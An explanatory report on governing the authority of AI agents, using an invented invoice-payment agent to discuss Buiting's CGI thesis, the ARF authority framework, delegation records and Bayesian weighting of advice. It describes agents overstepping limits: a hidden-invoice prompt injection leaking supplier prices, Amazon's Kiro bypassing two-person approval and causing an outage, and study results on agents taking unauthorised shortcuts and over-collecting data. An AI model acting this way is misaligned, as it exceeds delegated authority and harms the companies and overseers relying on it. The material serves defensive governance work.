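Most of these gaps concern purpose. The company wants the agent to pay debts, but the payment system receives only an amount, an account and perhaps an order number. It can require a matching order and a delivery note. These are good evidence of a debt but not proof, because a supplier can deliver broken goods or bill for work it did badly. A permission works well when the company can replace a purpose with facts a computer can look up, but poorly when the decision calls for judgement.

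Zuplo cites an analysis by Kiteworks, another vendor, in which 63 per cent of organisations could not enforce limits on the purposes for which agents act. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in a high figure, and respondents may have understood enforcement differently. The result is still plausible because few access systems have a field for purpose.

Some vendors propose asking a person to confirm what they intended. iProov, which makes face-recognition software, has released a specification under which a live face scan proves that a human approved a particular action. This would stop an agent from approving its own request with a stored password. The scan does not show that the person understood the request, and a clerk who scans their face 15 times a day will probably give each scan no more thought than a click.

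The other gap is that actions that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Help Net Security's article identifies three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to sensitive data, contact with the outside world, and exposure to content from untrusted sources. The invoice agent has had all three since version 1. It reads supplier records, emails suppliers about delivery notes, and opens invoices from anyone who sends one. An attacker could hide text in an invoice instructing the agent to email one supplier's prices to a competitor that is also on file. Every step would be within the agent's permissions, and neither the payment limit nor the ban on editing bank details would apply.

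The recommended remedy is to give no single component all three. The company could use one agent to read invoices and let it pass on only the supplier number, order number and amount. A second component could then send reminders from a fixed template. If the first agent could also pass on free text, that text might carry the hidden instruction to the second component.

A policy engine can also check combinations, but only those that somebody has thought of. The amended version 2 contains one that is easy to overlook. The company blocked the agent from editing bank details and relies on clerks to phone the supplier on a number already on file before they change an account. But the agent may still edit contacts. If those include phone numbers, a fraudster can email a new number, which the agent enters, and a month later email new bank details, which the agent passes to a clerk. The clerk then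 calls the number on file and reaches the fraudster. The company should either block the agent from editing phone numbers or give the clerks a separate list of numbers that the agent cannot change.

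## A versioned record of delegated authority: a study at CGI

A payment system can enforce a €5,000 limit, but it doesn't store who chose that figure, what evidence they had, or which other powers they refused to grant. A company needs those facts when it reviews the limit. Buiting's thesis, a master's design project deposited at the University of Groningen in April 2026, proposes a record of these facts and a procedure for updating it. The thesis is also the source of several definitions used so far.

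Buiting did the research at CGI, mainly in its Dutch business unit. CGI is an IT and business consulting firm with about 91,000 staff, according to CGI's *Trusted to deliver complex things well*.

### Authority that nobody approved

Thirteen practitioners took part in eleven interviews between December 2025 and February 2026. Buiting also attended internal briefings, watched demonstrations of CGI's governance tools, and read the internal documents that confidentiality rules allowed.

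CGI's AI governance included a responsible AI framework, a risk matrix, a delivery process for agents and a platform for sharing templates. One interviewee called the framework solid but said people didn't use it because they either didn't know about it or didn't want to. Buiting found this gap between documents and practice in seven of the eleven interviews. Difficulty turning principles into working rules also came up in seven.

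The risk matrix, for example, helps a team rate the risks of a proposed system, but has no place to record what the system is allowed to decide once it is running. Engineers and project teams therefore decided this themselves, through the tools they connected and the workflows they configured. Buiting calls this "implicit delegation".

The same thing could easily happen at the invoice company. Suppose the clerks' queue keeps filling with invoices that differ from their orders by a few cents. An engineer tells the agent to ignore differences of up to 2 per cent, and a colleague later raises the figure to 5 per cent. On an order of €4,000, the agent may now pay up to €200 too much without asking anyone. Both engineers were trying to clear the queue, and neither thought of the setting as giving the agent authority.

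The interviews provide less evidence that agents' authority keeps growing after launch. Buiting found expansion without structured reassessment in only two of the eleven interviews, and the thesis illustrates the problem with a quote from an interview that isn't one of those two. Buiting also chose the six themes before coding the interviews, which made it easier to confirm the diagnosis than to overturn it. Buiting suggests that people notice the nuisance of governance documents more readily than a slow expansion of authority. That is plausible, but most interviewees had little experience with mature agents and may not have seen an agent's authority expand.

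There is some evidence from outside CGI that agents can act beyond what people meant to delegate. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 publicly documented failures involving AI agents, a term they define broadly enough to include some chatbots. One of their 12 types of failure is the boundary violation, in which an agent reaches or acts beyond what its users understood they had delegated. They also describe a 2025 failure at Amazon, where an agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Public reports can show that such failures happen, but not how common they are.

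People also give agents more freedom as they get used to them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users approved every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. This may be a sensible response to good results, but at a company it would widen the agent's authority without anyone recording a decision.

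### The five gaps

From the literature and the interviews, Buiting derives five gaps in how organisations govern agents:

- **Boundary:** nobody has stated what the agent may do, so there is no baseline for judging later changes.
- **Escalation and review:** reviews follow the stages of a project, and a change in the agent's authority may not trigger one.
- **Classification of changes:** the organisation can't tell a routine improvement from an expansion of authority.
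- **Re-authorisation:** small changes accumulate after launch without a fresh decision.
- **Accountability:** several people share responsibility, and none of them owns the agent's authority throughout its life.

The missing boundary makes the other gaps harder to close. A reviewer who found the 5 per cent tolerance in the invoice agent's settings could not call it a breach unless the company had recorded which differences the agent may settle. But recording a boundary is not enough, because a company could describe its agent accurately at launch and never review the document again.

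### From the outer boundary to review

Buiting proposes the Delegation Governance Architecture, a four-part procedure. The company works through the first three parts before launching the agent and uses the fourth for as long as the agent runs.

The first part sets the outer boundary. The company describes the range of actions it might delegate and the conditions for doing so. It also lists types of action it will not delegate, regardless of what the agent can do. For the invoice agent, this list could include editing bank details, changing its own payment limit, and asking another agent to do either. The company also decides which later changes will require a review.

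The boundary can be wider than the agent's present authority. The invoice company might set an outer limit of €10,000 per invoice but let the agent pay only up to €1,000 at first. Raising the agent's limit to €5,000 would need a new decision within the existing boundary. A request to let the agent edit bank details would conflict with the list of prohibited actions, so the company would have to reconsider the boundary itself.

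In the second part, the company compares the agent's capabilities with the boundary and classifies each of the agent's actions as permitted, escalation-required or prohibited. It also specifies who receives each escalation, which can expose an impractical plan. For example, if every mismatched invoice goes to one clerk who works two days a week, suppliers will wait, and someone will soon be tempted to raise the tolerance.

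The third part covers monitoring and enforcement. The company decides what it needs to observe, which signals call for a response and what that response will be. It then checks whether its systems can do all this. If they can't, Buiting's rule is to reduce the agent's authority. For example, the invoice company wants the agent to edit a supplier's address only when the supplier has asked for the change, but the database cannot check whether the supplier asked. The company could make the agent attach the supplier's request to each edit, so that a clerk can inspect a sample. Otherwise it should withdraw the agent's right to edit addresses.

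This is probably the best rule in the thesis, because agents can exceed their authority even when nobody is attacking them. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave 13 language models tasks that offered both an authorised route and an unauthorised shortcut. The most capable models they tested exceeded their authority in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. On 86 per cent of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the models usually had an alternative. The researchers designed the tasks to be tempting, so these rates don't predict how agents behave in ordinary work. Some of the limits were also professional norms that the agent hadn't been told about.

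The most common breach was collecting too much data. In one example, an agent that only had to draft a follow-up email also searched a manager's mailbox. The invoice company should therefore log the records its agent opens as well as the payments it makes.

The fourth part is review, which starts after a trigger such as an incident, a model update or a scheduled date. The company compares the new evidence with the authority on record and judges whether any difference matters. It may conclude that the agent is still within its authority, that the agent has exceeded it, or that the position is unclear. It then leaves the authority unchanged, refines it or starts a full re-authorisation. If there is too little evidence, the company can ask for more before deciding.

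The four parts produce the case for granting authority, and a person or committee outside the procedure decides whether to grant it. Buiting expects some proposals will go ahead only with narrower authority or closer monitoring, and others will have to wait for better evidence.

### Which changes need a new decision

Under Buiting's distinction, better scanning software would normally leave the invoice agent's authority unchanged, while a new editing tool would change it. The thesis gives a sequence of steps for the cases in between but no thresholds, so each company has to write its own criteria.

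One useful criterion for the invoice agent would be the number of mismatched invoices it passes to clerks each month. Suppose that under version 2 clerks see 300 invoices a month, of which about 100 are mismatches. If mismatches occur independently, the number would fall below 80 by chance in fewer than one month in 50, so a month below 80 is a good reason for a review.

The cause might be innocent, such as a large supplier correcting its billing. To find out, the company can run the same invoices through the old and new models and examine those that only the old model would pass to a clerk. If the new model is settling disputes that the company had reserved for people, the update has changed the model's authority.

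The baseline matters as much as the threshold. Suppose each of five monthly updates reduces the number of escalated mismatches by 10 per cent, from 100 to 90, 81, 73, 66 and 59. If a review required a fall of more than 20 per cent from the previous month, none of these updates would trigger one, and the agent would end up settling about 40 mismatches a month that used to go to a clerk. Measuring the fall from the number at the last approval would trigger a review after the third update. A versioned record preserves that number for the comparison.

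The company also has to decide who classifies a change when it is unclear whether it alters the agent's authority. The engineer who proposes an update has a reason to call it routine, so it would be safer to treat unclear cases as changes to authority until the risk owner decides otherwise. Reductions in authority can take effect before the head of finance updates the record.

### The record for the invoice agent

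Buiting calls the record the Delegation Decision Artefact. It has five elements:

- the basis for the decision, including the purpose, assumptions, evidence and conditions of approval
- the outer boundary
- the delegated authority, with its three classes of action and its escalation conditions
- the arrangements for monitoring and enforcement
- the version history, including what triggered each review, the evidence, the outcome and the resulting changes

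The completed example promised in the thesis isn't included, so the record below is invented. Version 2 is the one the company approved after review.

| Element | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the decision | Pay small invoices faster; expected loss of €1,800 a month | Reduce clerks' approvals from 1,000 to 300 a month; expected loss of €5,300 a month before the morning check; error rate on larger invoices assumed, not measured |
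| Outer boundary | Supplier invoices up to €10,000; no editing of bank details, no change to its own limit, no asking another agent to do either | The same, with supplier phone numbers added to the prohibited edits |
| Permitted | Pay matched invoices up to €1,000; request missing delivery notes | Pay matched invoices up to €5,000; request missing delivery notes; edit suppliers' addresses and contact names |
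| Escalation-required | Larger invoices; all mismatches | Larger invoices; all mismatches; any payment within 30 days of a change of bank account |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Limit set in the payment system; monthly count of mismatches passed to clerks | The same, plus an overnight hold with a morning check, a log of supplier records opened, and a review if mismatches passed to clerks fall below 80 a month |
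| Version history | First grant of authority | Head of operations requested a higher limit and a tool for editing supplier records, including bank details. Company granted the limit with an overnight hold, and the tool without bank details or phone numbers. Limit returns to €1,000 if the morning check fails its monthly test |
| Risk owner and approval | Head of finance owns the risk; head of operations grants the authority with the head of finance's signature | The same |
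| Expiry | Next quarterly review | Next quarterly review |
| Sub-delegation | None | May ask the payment agent to schedule one approved payment at a time |

Unlike the agent's entry in the risk register, this record includes a request that the company refused. So if a new head of operations asks for access to bank details next year, the company won't have to work out the fraud risk again. The record also shows that nobody has measured the error rate on larger invoices, which weakens the evidence for version 2. Measuring it should be the first item at the next review.

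The last three rows are additions. Buiting's list surprisingly omits an owner, even though unclear accountability is one of the five gaps. A company could complete all five elements without naming the person who is accountable for a loss.

*Provable Compliance* (2026) proposes a similar versioned record with more of these details. An agent's entry includes who granted the authority, when it applies, which parties the agent may deal with, the rule on passing it to others, and the conditions for withdrawing it. This record is a better template for an agent that makes payments, but Buiting's better preserves the reasons for a decision.

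### How far Buiting tested it

Buiting evaluated the design in three ways, none of which involved a live agent.

The first was a paper exercise. Another Groningen student, Lazăr, had proposed a documentation workflow for CGI with four agents, called the parser, tracker, librarian and assistant. After seeing an early overview of Buiting's work, Lazăr added controls for deployment, rollback and review, and specified how much freedom each agent would have. Buiting later added a boundary for each agent, the three classes of action, monitoring signals and a structure for the record.

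The exercise suggests that asking about authority can improve a design. But it used only the idea behind the architecture, and the workflow was still a proposal. The architecture also assumes a single deployment and doesn't cover in detail how agents pass authority to one another, which could matter in a workflow with four agents.

The second part was a questionnaire for consulting directors at CGI's Groningen office, followed by a discussion. Six people answered the questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 5:

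| Question | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with agentic AI | 4.8 | 4–5 |
| Expected relevance within two years | 3.8 | 3–5 |
| Readiness of current processes to govern agents | 2.7 | 2–3 |
| Clarity of accountability for unapproved decisions by agents | 2.8 | 2–4 |
| Sufficiency of internal knowledge sharing | 2.2 | 1–4 |

Six people gave whole-number answers that averaged 2.7 and ranged from 2 to 3, so four chose 3 and two chose 2. Nobody rated CGI's readiness above the midpoint. The difference between 2.7 and 2.8 is one point from one person, so it is not meaningful.

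Three practitioners then attended the discussion, which covered only a shortened version of the model. They recognised the problem, and one said such a framework "should have been created three years ago", but they doubted whether CGI was organised to run it. Their answers suggest that people who work near the problem consider it real, but they had not used the architecture and could not say whether it solves the problem.

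The last part of the study checked CGI for nine functions that the architecture needs around it. Six existed in part. The three absent functions are the ones closest to the agent: writing the specification of its authority, monitoring whether it stays within that authority, and approving the authority before deployment. CGI had consultants, operations staff and approvers who could do this work, but it had not assigned the work to them.

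Buiting infers that other companies probably have similar gaps, since CGI's governance was relatively mature. The inference is reasonable but untested. The thesis also defines some of the missing functions in its own terms, such as a "delegation governance analyst", and few companies would have a role by that name. The more useful finding is that nobody at CGI had a mandate to review an agent's authority separately from the rest of a project.

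### Who responds when the agent fails

*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026), a proposal from July, covers two things that a signed record doesn't determine: which engineer gets the alert when an agent fails at night, and what that engineer may switch off. In conventional software, the team that owns a component usually fixes its defects and is on call when it breaks. This works less well for an agent, because a bad action may involve the model, the prompt, a tool and the manager who approved the system.

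Iyer therefore assigns owners to "surfaces", the places where such failures arise. Each surface has an alert and someone with the power to contain the damage. The table adapts the proposal to the invoice agent.

| Surface | Owner | Alert | Power to contain the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Owner of the supplier-editing tool | The tool changes a field that it shouldn't | Disable the tool |
| Sequence of actions | Owner of the invoice agent | The agent edits a contact, then requests a new bank account and a payment | Stop the agent's run |
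| Handover to the payment system | One person named jointly by both teams | The agent's confidence in its matches becomes more variable | Roll back both systems and correct payments already made |
| Model | Model owner | Accuracy falls or behaviour shifts | Restore the previous model after checking the effects on other systems |
| Unannounced changes | Change owner | A detector finds a new model version, prompt or tool | Freeze the agent |

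Iyer considers handovers the most neglected of these. Suppose the invoice agent reports a confidence of 0.73 that an invoice matches its order, but the payment system accepts only yes or no and treats this as a yes. Each team can truthfully report that its own software worked. Rollback also undoes only some of an agent's effects. Restoring the agent's old model on Tuesday does not reverse the payments the bank sent on Monday, so somebody needs the authority to recover the money.

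Iyer tested the proposal with a model of three kinds of team: conventional, mixed and built around agents. For each failure, a team scores up to two points for detecting it, two for containing it and two for passing it to a clear owner. Teams built around agents had five failures with a total of two points or fewer, while the other teams had none. Adding owners for tools, sequences of actions and handovers removed all five.

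This result depends heavily on the model's assumption that agent teams lack those three owners. Iyer acknowledges this and describes the findings as derived, not observed. Three engineering managers reviewed the framework, and in 90 of their 94 ratings they recognised the item from practice. That is some evidence that the failures are realistic, but the panel could not show whether naming an owner reduces losses.

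The two proposals fit together well. Iyer wants companies to detect changes instead of waiting for someone to record them, because a vendor can update a model without telling its customers. Buiting's review needs this kind of trigger. The detector also needs a record of what the company approved, or the engineer on call won't know whether the new behaviour is allowed.

Iyer's owners are mostly engineers, and none of them should decide whether the company accepts a possible loss of €132,500 in one day. An on-call engineer should be able to stop the invoice agent at any hour. Once the fault is fixed, engineers could also decide to restart it under its existing authority, but only the authorising manager and the risk owner should be able to widen that authority.

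### Is the record worth the effort?

Buiting didn't measure how much work the architecture would take, and lists this as a question for future research. The thesis divides the procedure into more than 20 functions, so the work could be considerable.

A rough calculation suggests that the record would still be worthwhile for the invoice agent. Suppose the first record takes five working days of staff time, three re-authorisations take two days each, and four quarterly reviews take half a day each. At €500 a day, the 13 days cost €6,500 in the first year. At that annual cost, the record would pay for itself if it helped prevent one €132,500 day of failed payments every 20 years. It could do so only by leading to decisions that the company would not otherwise have made, such as adding the overnight hold or refusing access to bank details.

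The same effort would be wasted on an agent that only asks suppliers for missing delivery notes. A company with 40 agents would spend €260,000 a year on full records for all of them, mostly to document harmless tasks. It would do better to keep full records only for agents that can move money, change important data or grant access, and to list the rest in an inventory, with one line for each. *Governing Agentic AI in Enterprise Workflows* (Mutale, Kumar and Sivasubramaniam, 2026) similarly argues for oversight that matches the risk of the workflow.

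The more serious objection is that CGI's staff already had a framework, a matrix and a delivery process that many of them didn't use. Buiting's remedy is another document, which staff under pressure to deliver a project could ignore for the same reasons. A long record might even do harm if managers sign it without reading it and then believe they have the agent under control.

The invoice company can reduce this danger by keeping the record to one page and making it part of work people already have to do. For example, payment system administrators could refuse to raise a limit or connect a tool unless the request includes the number of an approved version of the record. The matching tolerance needs the same protection, because if an engineer can still change it from 2 to 5 per cent without a request, the agent's authority will grow without the record being updated.

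## Authority as structured data: the Authority Resolution Framework

A one-page record of the invoice agent's authority suits managers, who can read it before they sign, but software can't easily use it. If the company had 40 agents and an auditor asked which could change a supplier's bank details, somebody would have to open 40 documents. If the company stored the same facts as structured data, with a fixed field for each, a short query would answer the question. A program could also compare every approved limit with the setting in the payment system each night and report any mismatch, such as a €5,000 limit that an engineer had entered as €50,000.

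Software could also check authority at the moment of payment. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) points out that this would help with people as well as agents. A finance director with a genuine login may release a payment under a delegation that the company has since amended. Blackburn and colleagues work for ChainIT, which sells a system for such checks, but any company that changes limits without changing logins has this problem.

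### A treasurer and a $500 limit

Before a company can store authority as data, it has to decide what authority consists of. In computing, an ontology is an explicit model of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. Weigand, Johannesson and Andersson build one for organisational policies in *Ontological analysis of policy-based decision making*. Their example is a treasurer who may pay invoices but needs the department head's written consent for international invoices above $500.

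In this model, the treasurer's authority comes from the organisation itself, although a manager has to act on its behalf. This fits ordinary practice, since a delegation doesn't usually lapse when the manager who signed it leaves. The delegation also covers the use of the organisation's resources, such as the money in its bank account.

The model separates a policy, which is a set of rights and duties between the organisation and its staff, from the document that describes it. A draft creates no rights until somebody with the power to activate it does so, for instance by signing or publishing it. A file that gives the invoice agent a €5,000 limit is therefore weak evidence that the limit applies unless it also records who put it into effect and when. Weigand and colleagues also distinguish the rules from the software that interprets them, which is similar to the distinction between delegated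 authority and a permission.

*The dual nature of organizational policies* (Weigand, Johannesson and Guizzardi, 2024) extends this work to four patterns, including one for delegation, and illustrates them with university examples. The examples suggest that the patterns can express real policies, but they are not evidence that anyone follows those policies.

Policy software usually returns a verdict, such as "permitted" or "prohibited". *What Does ODRL Mean?* (Mustafa, Lange and colleagues, 2026) observes that such a verdict leaves out who has the power to declare a violation. The paper studies ODRL, a language for writing permissions, prohibitions and duties that software can evaluate, and argues that any such language has to cover competence as well as conduct. The invoice agent's permission to pay up to €5,000 concerns conduct. The head of finance's power to lower that limit, and the agent's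 inability to raise it, concern competence. If a company encodes only conduct, its software can block a payment but can't look up who may overrule the block.

OMG (2025), an industry standards body, agreed to add a shared set of terms for business authorisations to its Commons library because several of its groups needed to describe legal and delegated authority.

### Five descriptions of the same company

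A company can describe a policy perfectly and still not follow it. The Authority Resolution Framework (ARF), proposed in August 2026, is meant to make that gap visible. It divides an organisation's descriptions of itself into five domains, which can become inconsistent with one another without anyone noticing. The last column applies them to the invoice company.

| Domain | What it describes | How it might disagree with the others |
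|---|---|---|
| Social | Roles and titles, and who really has influence | Clerks take unusual payments to a former head of operations who now runs another department |
| Business | The company's vocabulary | Purchasing calls an invoice "matched" if the quantity agrees; finance also requires the price to agree |
| Process | Official procedures | Clerks phone the supplier after changing a bank account instead of before |
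| Machine | Code, permissions and logs | The payment system still has last year's limit |
| Real-world | Physical and operational facts | The database shows a delivery that never arrived |

An experienced clerk would probably know that purchasing and finance use "matched" differently, but the agent applies whichever definition someone configured and cannot detect that the other department uses a different one.

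The domains overlap, and the list isn't meant to be complete. It is useful in practice as a set of places to look. An auditor who examined only permissions and logs would cover one row of the table.

### A record with six parts

ARF represents each item of authority as an "authority relation":

AR = (Actor, Action, Object, Domain-Context, Justification-Chain, DNA-Coefficient)

The actor is the role or agent that holds the authority. The action, such as approve or escalate, comes from a fixed list. The object is whatever the actor acts on. The context limits where the authority applies, for example to one country. The justification chain traces the authority back to a policy or a delegation. The DNA-Coefficient, the most original part, is a score for the gap between documented authority and actual practice, and zero means they match.

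ARF's main example is an invented consumer goods company. Country managers may approve discounts of up to 10 per cent, and larger ones need the regional director's approval. The company has just promoted a new director, but sales teams still take difficult cases to the previous one, who no longer has formal say over prices. An agent set up from the official list of roles would not have this information. In the sample record, the gap between official roles and actual practice is 0.52.

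The records use JSON-LD, a data format that gives each item an identifier to which other systems can refer. Here is a shortened record of the invoice agent's right to pay under version 2, with invented values:

```json
{
  "@type": "arf:AuthorityRelation",
  "arf:actor": "agent:invoice-agent",
  "arf:action": "arf:action:pay",
  "arf:object": {
    "@type": "biz:MatchedSupplierInvoice",
    "arf:resolvesTo": [
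      "process:invoice-matching",
      "sys:payment-limit",
      "world:delivery-received"
    ]
  },
  "arf:domainContext": {
    "arf:threshold": "5000",
    "arf:currency": "EUR"
  },
  "arf:justificationChain": {
    "@id": "policy:invoice-agent-v2",
    "prov:wasDerivedFrom": "policy:invoice-agent-v1"
  },
  "arf:dnaCoefficient": {
    "arf:divergenceMagnitude": 0.40,
    "arf:direction": "actual-exceeds-documented",
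    "arf:measuredAt": "2026-11-30"
  }
}
```

The entry under "resolvesTo" links the invoice to a step in the official process, a setting in the payment system and a fact about the world. When somebody saves the record, software can check that all three exist and are up to date, but it doesn't compare amounts. If an engineer set the payment limit to €50,000, the record would still pass because it points to the right setting. The company would have to add the nightly comparison itself.

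Before anyone uses the score to configure an agent, three people have to approve it. Someone from the business confirms that the documented policy is current, an engineer confirms that the evidence is complete, and someone from compliance, audit or risk confirms that the proposed use is proportionate. For the invoice agent, these could be the head of finance, the engineer who runs the payment system and an internal auditor. The rule is sensible because each can catch an error the other two would miss.

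ARF includes a sample query meant to return only records with all three confirmations. As written, it rejects a record only if a confirmation is present but blank, so a record with no confirmations would get through. This is easy to fix, but a company that copied the query could rely on a score that nobody had checked. Under ARF, the agent would also run the query before it acts and escalate if the gap is large. It would be safer for the payment system to run it, since an agent might skip the step.

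The framework treats control over an agent's design as a form of authority and recommends recording it separately, which companies could do without adopting the data format. The record would cover who sets the agent's objective and boundaries, and who controls the data it uses to look up its authority. At the invoice company, the engineer who can change the matching tolerance decides which disputes reach a clerk, yet appears in none of the company's approval tables.

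### A delegation record with an end date

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a much smaller record as part of a system for identifying agents. In their example, Alice owns a trading bot called AgentX and lets it trade up to $50,000 at a time for 30 days:

(Alice, AgentX, trade_upto_50k, *t*₁, *t*₂)

The bot may make a trade at time *t* only if four conditions hold:

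- Alice is the registered owner of AgentX.
- A delegation from Alice to AgentX covers this kind of trade.
- The time *t* falls between *t*₁ and *t*₂.
- Nobody has revoked the delegation.

A program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, checks these conditions before it carries out the trade. Trades above $10,000 also wait about 13 minutes to give a revocation time to take effect. In the worked example, the bot's response time rises from 200 to 280 milliseconds, a possible sign that somebody has swapped its model. Alice revokes the delegation one minute after the bot submits a $50,000 trade. The revocation becomes final about four minutes later, and the program rejects the trade when the 13 minutes end.

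The invoice agent's right to pay would look like this:

(head of finance, invoice agent, pay_upto_5k, 1 October 2026, 31 December 2026)

Under the four conditions, the person who delegates the authority must also be the agent's owner. This is a problem for the invoice company, where the head of operations grants the authority and the head of finance owns the risk, because the record has room for only one of them. The company could add a field for the second signature, but the authorisation test would not check it unless somebody also rewrote the test.

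Ramil and colleagues also acknowledge that their system can prove who is liable for a loss but can't make that person pay, except from money locked up in advance.

### Which mistakes each record catches

The two records fail in different places. The table assumes that the payment system checks the delegation record before every payment and that an analyst updates the ARF score once a quarter.

| What goes wrong | ARF record | Delegation record |
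|---|---|---|
| The agent settles price differences that the company reserved for clerks | Caught at the next measurement | Missed, because each payment is within the limit and the dates |
| The agent tries to pay on 4 January, after its right expired on 31 December | Missed, because the record has no end date | Caught before payment |
| A supplier splits a €9,000 bill into two invoices of €4,500 | Missed | Missed |

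The first row describes the loosened matching tolerance. Suppose 100 mismatches a month should go to a clerk, but the agent now settles 40 of them. An analyst who compared the official decision-maker with the actual one would find a gap of 40 per cent, as in the sample record above.

However, that record concerns the agent's right to pay matched invoices, so the analyst could just as reasonably measure the gap against all the agent's payments. Including the 40 mismatches, the agent makes 3,740 payments a month, about 1 per cent of which fall outside its documented right. The same behaviour scores either 0.40 or 0.01. ARF has no rule for choosing between them, and a manager who saw only 0.01 would probably do nothing.

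Catching the split bill requires a limit on the total. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a signed record that can include such a limit, for example a maximum sum for the period in which the record is valid. Each permission also belongs to one of three classes, "auto", "confirm" or "forbid", much like Buiting's permitted, escalation-required and prohibited actions. The company could let the agent pay each supplier up to €5,000 a month automatically and require confirmation beyond that. The second invoice for €4,500 would then go to a clerk. So would many honest invoices from regular suppliers, and checking them might take up much of the time that the agent saves.

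A total is also harder to enforce than a limit per payment. If a supplier has €5,000 left for the month and two €4,000 invoices arrive in the same second, a system that checks both against the same balance will pay both. Blackburn and colleagues avoid this by reserving the money for one payment before the system considers the next. Agents that pass work to other agents create a similar problem. Under the rules in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), an agent can't pass on a larger budget than it has left.

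These richer records are still mostly unproven designs. Racioppi has planned an evaluation of Mandato but reports no results, and concedes that its rules constrain an agent's authority but not its judgement.

### Rules with several steps

An ARF record has only one action and one object, so it can't fully express some of the company's most important rules. When a supplier asks to change its bank account, a clerk has to phone the supplier, then update the account, and then approve any payment to it for the next 30 days. The company could write a separate record for each step, but ARF has no field to show that the call must come before the update, or that the update starts a 30-day period. Even the treasurer's $500 rule has two steps, because consent must come before payment.

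The delegation record has the same weakness. Its time window is fixed in advance, whereas the 30 days begin whenever a supplier changes banks.

Software can enforce rules about the order of actions if it records what the agent has already done. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of each session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. This could stop an agent from editing a bank account and then paying into it. If the history covered only one session, though, a fraudster could wait and send the invoice the following week. To enforce the 30-day rule, the company needs to store the date of the last change in the supplier's record, where the payment system can check it every time.

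### Can informal authority be measured?

ARF includes three ways to estimate the gap between documented and practised authority. An analyst can sample past decisions and compare the official approver with the person who, according to emails and notes, drove each one. Data on meetings and messages can show who is at the centre of the organisation's communication. Short interviews can reveal whom staff would consult about a difficult case. The DNA-Coefficient combines the results into one number, but ARF doesn't specify how to weight them.

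Nobody has yet tested any of these methods as part of the framework, although a pilot is planned. Difficulties are likely. Decisions made in a corridor conversation leave no written record, so the records are thinnest where authority is most informal. A person at the centre of an email network may have great influence or may only organise the meetings. Staff may consult a former director and then ignore the advice. Analysing employees' messages also raises privacy problems, and in some countries the company would have to consult its works council first.

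Even the direction of the gap can be hard to express. The score comes with a label for whether actual authority is above or below the documented role. In the discount example, authority has moved from the new director to a former director who now has another job. The sample record labels this as actual authority exceeding documented authority, which doesn't describe the position of the new director, who has lost authority.

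An AI agent has no personal relationships with colleagues, and the company can log everything it does, so part of its informal authority is easier to measure than a person's. But the log can be misleading when people approve the agent's work. For example, a clerk might approve every invoice above €5,000 without reading it. The agent is then in effect making the decisions, but the analysis of past decisions would show no gap because the clerk is both the official and the recorded approver.

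*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes a related problem, the "formation–authorisation gap", which is the difference between the considerations that matter to a decision and those that the person authorising it can still see, understand and challenge. If the agent prepares a €30,000 payment for ten machines and leaves out that two arrived broken, even a careful clerk would see no reason to object. This gap, too, is a proposed concept, not an established measure.

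Experiments can reveal more than records about who is deciding. The planted errors that test a clerk's attention also help with this. If the clerk catches only three out of 20, the agent has most of the authority, regardless of the approval table. The company could also remove a relevant fact from a few test forms and count how often the clerk asks for it. It has no such test for the new sales director, because a company can't plant a false reputation and see who defers to it.

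Informal authority can therefore be measured for some individual decisions, but a single score for all of it is premature. The invoice company would do better to store the finding "the agent settled 40 of 100 mismatches in November" than to convert it to 0.40, because the head of finance would know what to do about the finding.

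## Changing an agent's authority as evidence comes in: a Bayesian rule

A head of finance who learns that the agent settled 40 of 100 mismatches in November still has to decide whether to change its authority. A written rule could help, for example by letting the agent pay larger invoices once its error rate is low enough. The company sees only the errors in the invoices it has checked, so it has to estimate the true error rate. Bayesian updating is a standard way to do this.

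### How Bayesian updating works

Bayesian updating assigns a probability to each possibility and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. Each possibility becomes more or less probable depending on how well it predicted the evidence.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new agent is faulty. A faulty agent would get one invoice in ten wrong, and a sound one would get one in a hundred wrong. A clerk checks one invoice and finds an error. The weight on "faulty" is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010, and the weight on "sound" is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009. Dividing the first weight by the sum of the two gives a 53 per cent chance that the agent is faulty. If the invoice had been correct, the chance would have fallen only from 10 to about 9 per cent. When errors are rare, one error changes the estimate far more than one success does, so a company can lose confidence in an agent much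 faster than it gains it.

### Authority as a weight on advice

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, uses Bayesian updating to decide how far an organisation should follow an AI system's advice from one decision to the next. Authority in this model is a weight, α, between 0 and 1:

decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The reference recommendation comes from a process that the organisation has already validated. If the AI recommends putting 80 per cent of a portfolio into shares, the reference process recommends 40 per cent, and α is 0.25, the organisation puts in 50 per cent.

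The invoice company would have to choose how to translate a weight of 0.25 into a decision right, because a payment either goes through or doesn't. It could set a lower payment limit, or allow a quarter of invoices to be paid without review.

At each step, the AI gives probabilities for the market's hidden state, makes a recommendation and states its confidence. The model also tracks the reference recommendation, the AI's past reliability and a measure of risk.

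The model first adjusts yesterday's probabilities for the chance that the market has changed. Suppose that yesterday the organisation put the chance of a calm market at 80 per cent. If calm markets stay calm 90 per cent of the time and turbulent ones turn calm 20 per cent of the time, the chance of a calm market today is 76 per cent before any new evidence. The AI then puts 30 per cent on calm and 70 per cent on turbulent. The updated chance of a calm market is (0.76 × 0.30) ÷ (0.76 × 0.30 + 0.24 × 0.70), or 58 per cent.

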